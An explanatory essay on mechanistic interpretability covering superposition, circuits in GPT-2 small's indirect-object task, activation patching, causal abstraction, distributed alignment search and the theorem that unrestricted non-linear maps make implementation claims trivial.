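# Features and circuits in neural networks: what it takes for a circuit to realise a feature, and how unique the match is

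## Features, circuits and what it means for one to realise the other

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Its results usually match a property that people can understand to parts of the network. For example, a researcher might report that a language model represents which name occurs twice in a sentence, and that a few identifiable parts of the model compute this. Which name occurs twice is a feature of the input, and those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The circuit realises the feature if it is the mechanism by which the network represents that feature.

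A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Typically, a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with the input. Researchers look for features in these activations.

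The subject took its present form with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, from which a patient reader can recover algorithms. The third, called universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". *Zoom In* modelled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

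Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at particular angles. Some of the evidence came from the neurons' activations, for instance on photographs that the researchers gradually rotated. Other evidence came from the weights. The weights into a curve detector connect it to earlier curve and line detectors arranged along the path of the curve, and the weights out of it connect it to later detectors of circles and spirals. The researchers counted these as two arguments, one about how the feature is implemented and one about how it is used. They were right to separate them, because a network can compute something that no later neuron uses.

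### Inside a transformer

Most later work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described as a communication channel between layers. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every component adds its output to it:

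residual stream after layer *n* = embedding + the outputs of all attention heads and MLP layers up to layer *n*

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's vector. An MLP layer treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

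Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can ask what each one contributed. The same arrangement lets anyone rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a feature may lie along any direction.

### More directions than dimensions

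If a unit vector *w* is the direction for a feature, the usual measure of the feature's strength in an activation vector *h* is the dot product *w·h*. When several features are present, their vectors add up. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than *n* features by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

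*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Place three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the plane can store three features without error if only one is present at a time. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so each of the two is read at half its true strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one.

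So the scheme helps when features seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

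Whether large language models work this way is less certain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to several unrelated things without it. They also list representations that do not lie along straight directions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Researchers use it both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for the neuron or direction that stands for that property. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. If "feature" means the property, then realisation is a relation between two different things, and it makes sense to ask whether a feature has one vehicle or several.

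### One sentence as a test case

The field's standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

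Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

One definition of a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. The nodes are components, mainly attention heads, and the edges are the interactions between them. An earlier definition, from a 2020 essay, used features as the nodes, so the word "circuit" covers two rather different kinds of diagram. To find out what a circuit does on its own, experimenters remove the contribution of everything outside it, which is called ablation, and examine the model's output.

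There are several ways to remove a contribution. The crudest is to set it to zero, because later components may rely on its usual value. Replacing it with its average over a set of sentences removes information that varies between them, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

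Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one sentence, saves an activation, then runs the model on a second sentence with the saved value in place of the original and measures how the logits change. The main advice in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is to choose the sentences carefully, because a patch can only reveal components that are sensitive to the difference between them. Changing "John and Mary" to "Mary and John" changes the position of the answer but not the answer itself. Making Mary the giver changes the answer, and making Alice the giver means that no name repeats. None of these changes would reveal a component that only signals that a name should come next.

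### Five claims in one

Suppose someone says that certain heads in GPT-2 small realise a feature, namely whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. That statement contains at least five claims, and each can be false while others are true.

1. The network represents the feature: its activations differ according to where the repeated name stood.
2. The network uses it: the answer depends on that difference.
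3. These components compute it: the named heads produce the difference from the words of the sentence.
4. No other components do: nothing outside the circuit does the same job, whether alongside it or in reserve.
5. The same holds in other training runs and other models.

Other papers draw these distinctions differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so the network's use of the feature is part of their definition. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels that all concern a single network. At the lowest level, some decoder that reads the activations predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores them. At the highest, an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

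The gap between representing a property and using it is the easiest to overlook, because probes, the standard tool for finding representations, cannot detect it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals *x*. A probe on the first unit would recover the input perfectly, but the weight from that unit to the output is zero, so an experimenter could set the unit to any value without changing the output.

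Something very similar happens in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations at each position, and its output matrix maps them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. This erases at least 2,304 dimensions, so nothing later in the model can respond to them. Makelov and colleagues searched the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP for one direction along which a patch would make the model behave as if the two names had been swapped. Patching along the best direction they found cut the logit gap between the names by 46.7% on average. They then split that direction into the part that the output matrix erases and the part that it lets through. Patching the erased part alone had no effect, as it must, and patching the other part alone cut the gap by only 13.5%.

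Most of the combined effect must therefore have come from variation along the erased part, so the activations there differ with the order of the names. A probe could detect that order there, even though the rest of the model cannot. The model does use name order elsewhere. Patching a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 lowered the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and flipped the answer in 74.8% of cases.

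The three-unit network shows why the combined patch worked even though half of it was inert. The network's second unit is always zero in normal operation, but the output would respond if it changed. Patching from an input *x′* into an input *x* along the diagonal between the first two units sets the second unit to (*x′* − *x*)/2. The output is then 2 × (*x′* − *x*)/2 + *x*, which is *x′*, exactly as if the input had changed. The patch has carried a difference from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into the second, which does. An intervention with the predicted effect is still better evidence of use than a probe, but it can create a pathway that the network does not normally use.

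In the toy case, Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer gives the diagonal direction the role of the third unit, so only the choice of axes makes one of them the "real" carrier. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which is a reason, though perhaps not a conclusive one, to prefer the residual-stream direction.

A smaller experiment shows how convincing a mere correlate can look. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and counted a success only when the model wrote the right name, which it did on 79.7% of them. A logistic-regression probe on the layer-8 residual stream would rank a random failure above a random success about 93% of the time. The strongest single correlate of failure was a direction labelled "cryptographic keys", taken from a sparse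 autoencoder, which is a learned dictionary of candidate features. The direction was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. Removing the direction's contribution did not help, as the number of correct answers among the 45 went from three to two. This counts against the obvious explanation that the model fails because it takes "keys" in the wrong sense. Across five random draws of the prompts, the model continued to have difficulty with "the keys", but this direction was the top correlate in only one draw.

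Testing for exclusivity raises a different difficulty, because the result can depend on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from an intact sentence into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the altered sentence into the intact one tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but disrupting either one breaks it. If C needs only one of them, disrupting A alone has no effect because B is enough. A researcher who disrupts components one at a time would then conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over only after the experimenter disables others.

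The demand for a unique circuit also faces a philosophical objection. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, any more than an organism does, since biologists describe organisms as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. This seems right for descriptions at different levels of detail. A diagram of attention heads and a finer diagram of directions inside them could both be accurate. But the objection does not reconcile two diagrams at the same level of detail that assign the same step to different heads, so anyone who claims that a circuit is unique has to specify the level of detail.

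*Zoom In* offered curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and other image networks as evidence of universality, the idea that the same features and circuits form across training runs and models, but called this evidence "anecdotal". Olah and colleagues argued that finding correlated neurons in two networks is not enough, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate while being different features. Better evidence would require characterising the features separately in each network, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. If universality held in its strongest form, they thought, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

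## Implementing an algorithm as a causal mapping

A claim about one feature is usually part of a larger claim about an algorithm. If GPT-2 small solves the IOI task by finding the repeated name and discarding it, then something in the network has to correspond to "the repeated name", and something later has to act on it. Implementation is the relation between the algorithm and the network, and philosophers were debating it decades before anyone looked for circuits in language models.

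### Putnam's rock

Under the simplest definition, a system implements an algorithm if someone can map the system's physical states to the algorithm's states so that the two sequences always match. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this definition makes the notion of implementation empty, because every ordinary object would implement every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

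*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation constantly alters the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice, and the seven minutes correspond to seven separate sets of states, *s*1 to *s*7. An automaton that alternates between A and B can be mapped onto the rock by defining "a" as being in *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7, and "b" as being in *s*2, *s*4 or *s*6. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires, and the same method works for any automaton without inputs. The philosopher Shagrir recounts a similar claim by John Searle, who said that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar.

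Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run. An automaton also has rules for states it does not enter in that run, and a system that implements it would have to follow those rules if it were in the corresponding states. Putnam's mapping does not guarantee this, or even the transitions that did occur, since with slightly different surroundings at 12:03 the rock might have ended up in a different state. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) later defended the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states from one run.

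However, Chalmers also showed that "what if" conditions alone do not solve the problem. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of combined states, so there are enough sequences to cover every possible run of the automaton. By these conditions, any such system implements every automaton without inputs, and even marks on a rock can serve as the dial.

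The problem arises because the automaton's state at each moment is a single label with no internal structure. Chalmers therefore used automata whose state is a list of components. A physical system implements one of these only if it has a separate part for each component and the causal relations among the parts match the rules that connect the components. This would be very hard to check in a brain, but in an artificial neural network an experimenter can set any activation to any value and observe the result.

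### Causal models and maps between them

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define this idea precisely in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting with the inputs and working forward. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms, and a hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, so that its variable no longer depends on other variables.

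Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The obvious algorithm has four inputs, *A*1 to *A*4, which for simplicity are each 0 or 1. A variable *B*1 is 1 if *A*1 equals *A*2 and 0 otherwise, *B*2 does the same for *A*3 and *A*4, and the output *C* is 1 if *B*1 equals *B*2 and 0 otherwise.

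Let *L* be the low-level model, here the network, and *H* the high-level model, here the algorithm. An exact transformation is a pair of maps. The first, τ, converts the values of all the variables in *L* into values of the variables in *H*. The second, ω, converts interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, the two maps must satisfy

τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*))

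A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. If the network implements the algorithm, both methods give the same result.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and the groups do not overlap. Each group has an alignment map that converts its activations into a value of the corresponding variable. The description omits network variables that belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, proved that any such alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging the others into groups, and then merging values that make no difference to the algorithm.

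A translation, by contrast, keeps every detail. It uses a one-to-one map to describe the same system with new variables, much as tilting the axes gives points in a plane new coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two ideas to define implementation. *L* implements *H* if *H* is an "abstraction under translation" of *L*, meaning that *H* is a constructive abstraction of some translation of *L*. So a network implements an algorithm if, after a suitable change of coordinates, separate groups of coordinates play the causal roles of the algorithm's variables. The definition allows very different networks to implement the same algorithm.

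Whether a network implements an algorithm depends heavily on which translations count as suitable. Rotations are a fairly restricted class, but if every one-to-one function were allowed, almost any network would implement almost any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difficulty with a second circuit for the same task. In this circuit, *D*1 records whether the first pair is equal, *D*2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and *C* copies *D*2. *D*1 has no effect on the output. Yet if *B*1 is defined as *D*1, and *B*2 as 1 when *D*1 equals *D*2 and 0 otherwise, the new variables behave exactly like those of the original algorithm.

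The second circuit is strange because setting *B*1 to 1 changes one mechanism in the original algorithm but two in the circuit, where an experimenter has to fix *D*1 at 1 and also rewire *D*2 so that it compares only *A*3 with *A*4. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but they admit that many people would disagree. They also do not think every true claim of implementation explains much.

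Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter notion, which requires every mechanism of the algorithm to match some arrangement of mechanisms in the network. Constructive abstraction requires only that the algorithm and the network agree on the results of interventions.

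### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote out the weights of a small network for the equality task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

first layer = (ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2), ReLU(*x*2 − *x*1), ReLU(*x*3 − *x*4), ReLU(*x*4 − *x*3))

If *x*1 equals *x*2, the first two units are both 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. Let *p* be the sum of the first two units and *q* the sum of the last two. With inputs of 0 or 1, *p* is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and *q* does the same for the second pair. The next layer and the output are

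second layer = (ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p*, *q*)

*y* = |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)

The output weights are therefore 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The network's answer is "same" if *y* is at most 0.

| Input | First layer | Second layer | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs equal | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | same |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), one pair unequal | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | different |
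| (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs unequal | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | same |

(Geiger, Harding and Icard also apply a ReLU to *y*, which turns −1.98 into 0 and leaves every answer as it was.)

The proposed alignment assigns *B*1 to the first two units of the first hidden layer, *B*2 to the other two, and *C* to the output. The alignment map for *B*1 gives 1 if its two units have equal values and 0 if they differ. The alignment leaves the second hidden layer unassigned.

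To test the alignment, an experimenter performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching whose result is compared with the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), both of which give the answer "different". The experimenter copies the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run. This changes the first layer from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0), so *p* and *q* are both 1, *y* is −1.98, and the answer becomes "same". In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets *B*1 to 0 while *B*2 stays at 0, so *C* is 1, which also means "same". The algorithm's prediction is correct even though neither input produces that answer by itself.

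Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. After a swap of the first two units, *p* comes from the source and *q* from the base, and *y* is at most 0 exactly when *p* = *q*. All 256 swaps therefore match, so IIA is 100%, and by symmetry it is also 100% for *B*2. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA includes ordinary accuracy as a special case.

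A wrong alignment scores lower, though perhaps not as low as expected. Suppose *B*1 is assigned to the first hidden unit alone. This unit responds to (1, 0) but not to (0, 1), so it misses half of the unequal pairs. The result matches on 176 of the 256 base-source pairs, or 69%. Doing nothing would score 50%, because the base and source have the same value of *B*1 in half of the pairs, and there the answer should not change. On the 128 pairs where the answer should change, the one-unit alignment is right only half the time.

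For this reason, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports the two kinds of pair separately. It notes that a method that has found nothing can get a perfect score if none of the swaps in the test should change the output. IIA always depends on which pairs the experimenter draws, so a single percentage means little without a description of those pairs.

Some hypotheses can be ruled out without swapping any values. One example is the hypothesis that the first two units store the value of *x*1. Both units are 0 whether *x*1 and *x*2 are both 0 or both 1, so no alignment map could recover *x*1 from them.

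### Learning the rotation

The hand-built network has separate units for each variable because its designers gave it separate units. Training rewards correct answers, whichever neurons produce them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It has two hidden units:

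*u* = 0.94*x*1 − 0.34*x*2

*v* = 0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2

The network answers "true" if *u* + *v* is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. But each unit mixes the two inputs, because the axes are rotated by 20 degrees. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying *u* across gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". This is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of *u*, so the IIA is 94% even though *u* mixes the two variables. Rotating the hidden coordinates back by 20 degrees recovers *x*1 and *x*2, and every swap then gives the predicted answer.

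Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, *k*. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the output that each swap ought to produce. DAS then adjusts a *k*-dimensional subspace of the layer's activations until swaps within that subspace produce those outputs as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the columns of a matrix *U* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, a swap replaces the base activation *h*b with

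*h*b + *UU*ᵀ(*h*s − *h*b)

where *h*s is the source activation. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

The original method learned a full rotation of the layer and treated the first *k* rotated coordinates as the feature. *RAVEL* (2024), which compares interpretability methods, learns only the *k* vectors it needs, because computing the full rotation matrix takes a lot of computation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a variant called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to use, to the language model Alpaca.

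Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on networks trained on the equality task. Each object was a random vector of four numbers, each network had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, and the networks gave the right answer on objects that were not in the training data. The best DAS alignment had an IIA of 100% for swaps of both equality variables in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation. DAS reached no more than 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, which suggests that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then.

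Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for *B*1 merely stored the objects themselves. They looked inside it for a smaller subspace that held the identity of the first object, but the one they found had an IIA of about 50%, no better than chance. So the network seems to represent the relation "same" separately from the objects.

The result was different for BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that acted as a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But this subspace split almost perfectly into parts for the two words, with an IIA of up to 98% for a part that held only one word's identity. The subspace contained a pair of word representations, from which later layers could compute entailment, rather than a representation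 of entailment itself. The IIA of 100% did not distinguish between these possibilities.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the trained equality network needs a rotation. Chang and colleagues trained ten such networks from different seeds and swapped selected neurons without a rotation, using a scaling factor for each neuron. The average IIA was 99.3%, against 99.7% for DAS. In one of the ten networks, their method used six neurons for the first comparison and five for the second, with scaling factors that averaged 1, so these were close to ordinary swaps. The earlier brute-force search had considered only blocks of adjacent neurons, so it would have missed a scattered set.

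In the same network, the DAS subspace had ten dimensions for the first comparison and four for the second. Two quite different interventions therefore counted as interventions on the same variable. Chang and colleagues say that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

DAS searches for directions that give a high IIA, so it might also find structure that is not really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for small networks, but the result for very wide ones is more a reason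 for caution, because DAS found useful directions in a network that had learned nothing.

### Three tests for representation

An algorithm's variables usually mean something. *B*2, for example, stands for the fact that two objects are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria to judge whether the matching part of the network also represents this property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

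The last two units of the hand-built network's first layer pass the first two tests. They are both 0 exactly when *x*3 equals *x*4, so they carry the information. If an experimenter changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the answer changes whatever the first pair is, so the network uses that information.

Use is harder to establish in the second circuit, where *D*1 records whether the first pair is equal but has no effect on the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the vehicle of the representation here cannot be just a set of states. They identify it through the whole operation that fixes *D*1 and rewires *D*2. But only an experimenter performs that operation, so it is hard to see how the circuit uses information in it when running normally.

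If we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1) but replace the values of the last two first-layer units with those from a run on (0, 0, 1, 0), these units misrepresent the second pair as unequal, and the network gives the wrong answer. With inputs of 0 and 1, however, this network never makes such a mistake unless someone intervenes.

Suppose that a trained network, without any intervention, handles every input correctly except for one unequal pair, which puts the relevant units into the state that normally goes with equal pairs. An algorithm that treats this pair as equal, but is otherwise identical to the correct algorithm, matches the network perfectly. By the definition of implementation, the network strictly speaking implements this second algorithm, under which the units are not in error, even though it would be natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as equal.

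The same choice comes up with GPT-2 small, which usually fails on IOI sentences about "the keys". A rule with an exception for keys would fit its behaviour better than the plain rule, but would make the failure part of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for still preferring the less accurate account. A simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Either reason requires evidence beyond the swaps that established the match.

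## Why a mapping with no limits proves too much

The definition of implementation leaves open which translations count as suitable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every one-to-one translation is suitable, a network that solves a task and meets a few further conditions implements every algorithm that solves that task.

Putnam reached a similar conclusion in his argument about the rock. Chalmers answered that a system must have a separate part for each variable and must respond correctly to changes that never occur in an ordinary run. The mappings in the new theorem meet both requirements, so Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

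### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of strings of text and of digital images.
2. Every layer is injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations there. The activations at any layer therefore determine the input.
3. At every layer, and for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
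4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The algorithm must also solve the task, so the network and the algorithm agree on all outputs. The theorem therefore does not show that a network that tests equality implements an unrelated program such as WordStar. It concerns algorithms that reach the same answers by different steps, but these are the ones interpretability researchers most want to tell apart. It also covers only interventions that swap in values that arise in some run, as ordinary interchange interventions do.

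Injectivity can fail because a ReLU discards information. In the hand-built equality network, for example, the first layer does not distinguish the pair (0, 0) from (1, 1). For transformers with random weights, however, Sutter and colleagues proved that injectivity holds with probability 1. Two inputs could collide only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. The proof assumes that activations have unlimited precision, which computers only approximate. In a trained equality network, the researchers checked 1.28 million random inputs, with ten different seeds, and found no collisions.

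### How the proof works

For example, suppose each input in the equality task is four values of 0 or 1, and some layer has different activations for each of the 16 inputs. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so that (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. We then describe the layer with two new coordinates, giving the activations for input *n* the coordinates (*n*, *n*). The first coordinate will represent *B*1, the variable that records whether the first pair is equal, and no experiment will change the second.

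*B*1 is easy to read from the first coordinate. If the coordinate is 8, the input was (1, 0, 0, 0), so its first pair is unequal and *B*1 is 0. We could read any other property of the input the same way.

Next, let input 2 be the base and input 8 the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 2). No input produces this combination, so the designer of the translation can choose which activations it stands for. According to the algorithm, *B*1 is now 0 and the second pair, which still comes from the base, is unequal, so the answer should be "same". By the third condition, some activations make the network answer "same", so the designer picks a set of these that is not yet in use and assigns it to (8, 2). Once the designer has done the same for the other 239 mixed combinations, every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

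The full proof does this layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. Each coordinate gets a different real number for every state the network can reach. There are always enough numbers because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. For a similar reason, whatever answer is required, there are always unused activations that give it. The spare unit in each layer preserves the information about earlier variables that later steps need.

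Such a translation contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The designer works out what the algorithm would do after each swap, then finds activations that make the network do it. Sutter and colleagues accept that this amounts to extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a translation from a limited number of examples.

### Random networks that pass the test

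Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three families of maps to find out what can be learned. The simplest maps assigned whole neurons to variables, and the next were linear maps of the kind DAS learns. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which compute non-linear functions that can be undone exactly.

On the equality task, linear maps reproduced the original DAS study's finding that IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the two comparisons happen in the early layers, while one using non-linear maps would have no reason to prefer any layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

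The language-model experiment tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi ... Juana gave it to Kristi") or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The researchers also tested copies of the largest model saved during training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including the start. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model.

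Random networks do not solve the task, and neither do the two smallest Pythia models after training, so none of these results meet the theorem's fifth condition. They are still possible because the proof uses this condition only to guarantee the right answer when nobody intervenes. A translation cannot change that answer, because translating activations into new coordinates and back leaves them unchanged. After a swap, however, the activations depend on the translation, and a flexible one can steer them towards the required answer. A network can therefore answer correctly after every swap even if it answers at random when nobody intervenes.

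Strictly, the small models do not implement the algorithm even when their IIA is 100%, because their outputs differ from the algorithm's on ordinary runs. IIA would reveal this if the test included many pairs in which the base and the source were the same sentence, but random draws rarely produce such pairs. Reporting accuracy without swaps alongside IIA, as the researchers did, reveals the problem. But it would not show that a network solves the task by some other algorithm.

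Even the non-linear maps failed for one algorithm, which stores the first object, *x*1, and compares it with the others later. Its IIA stayed near 50% on new inputs and did not exceed 55% even on the 1.28 million examples used to fit the map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map could fit them at over 99%, so the map seems to have been too small for the full table. Geiger, Harding and Icard take such failures as a sign that the required translations are very complex. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for most of the others were learnable in practice.

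### Allowing only linear maps

The usual way to restore a limit is to allow only linear maps, and another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. The task was to evaluate "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)", where *P*, *Q* and *R* each stand for the equality of two objects. One algorithm works out the two brackets and joins them with "or". A second works out "*P* or *R*" and joins the result to *Q* with "and", which always gives the same answer. The researchers trained a network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave an IIA of 100% for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. In another network, trained on the second algorithm instead, linear maps gave 100% for the second and about 65% for the first. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for both algorithms in both networks.

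This is good evidence that two algorithms can be told apart with linear maps when they can't be with non-linear ones. But the training placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which is the easiest arrangement to find with a linear map, so the experiment could not test what happens when a network stores a variable non-linearly.

Some networks do store variables that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines how far the activation moves along that direction. If it moves 1 unit for the first position and 0.1 for the second, the network stores "A, A" as 1.1 along A's direction, and "A, B" as 1 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. No fixed subspace holds the second symbol alone, because the first symbol uses the same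 directions with larger movements. A linear swap would therefore change both symbols or neither.

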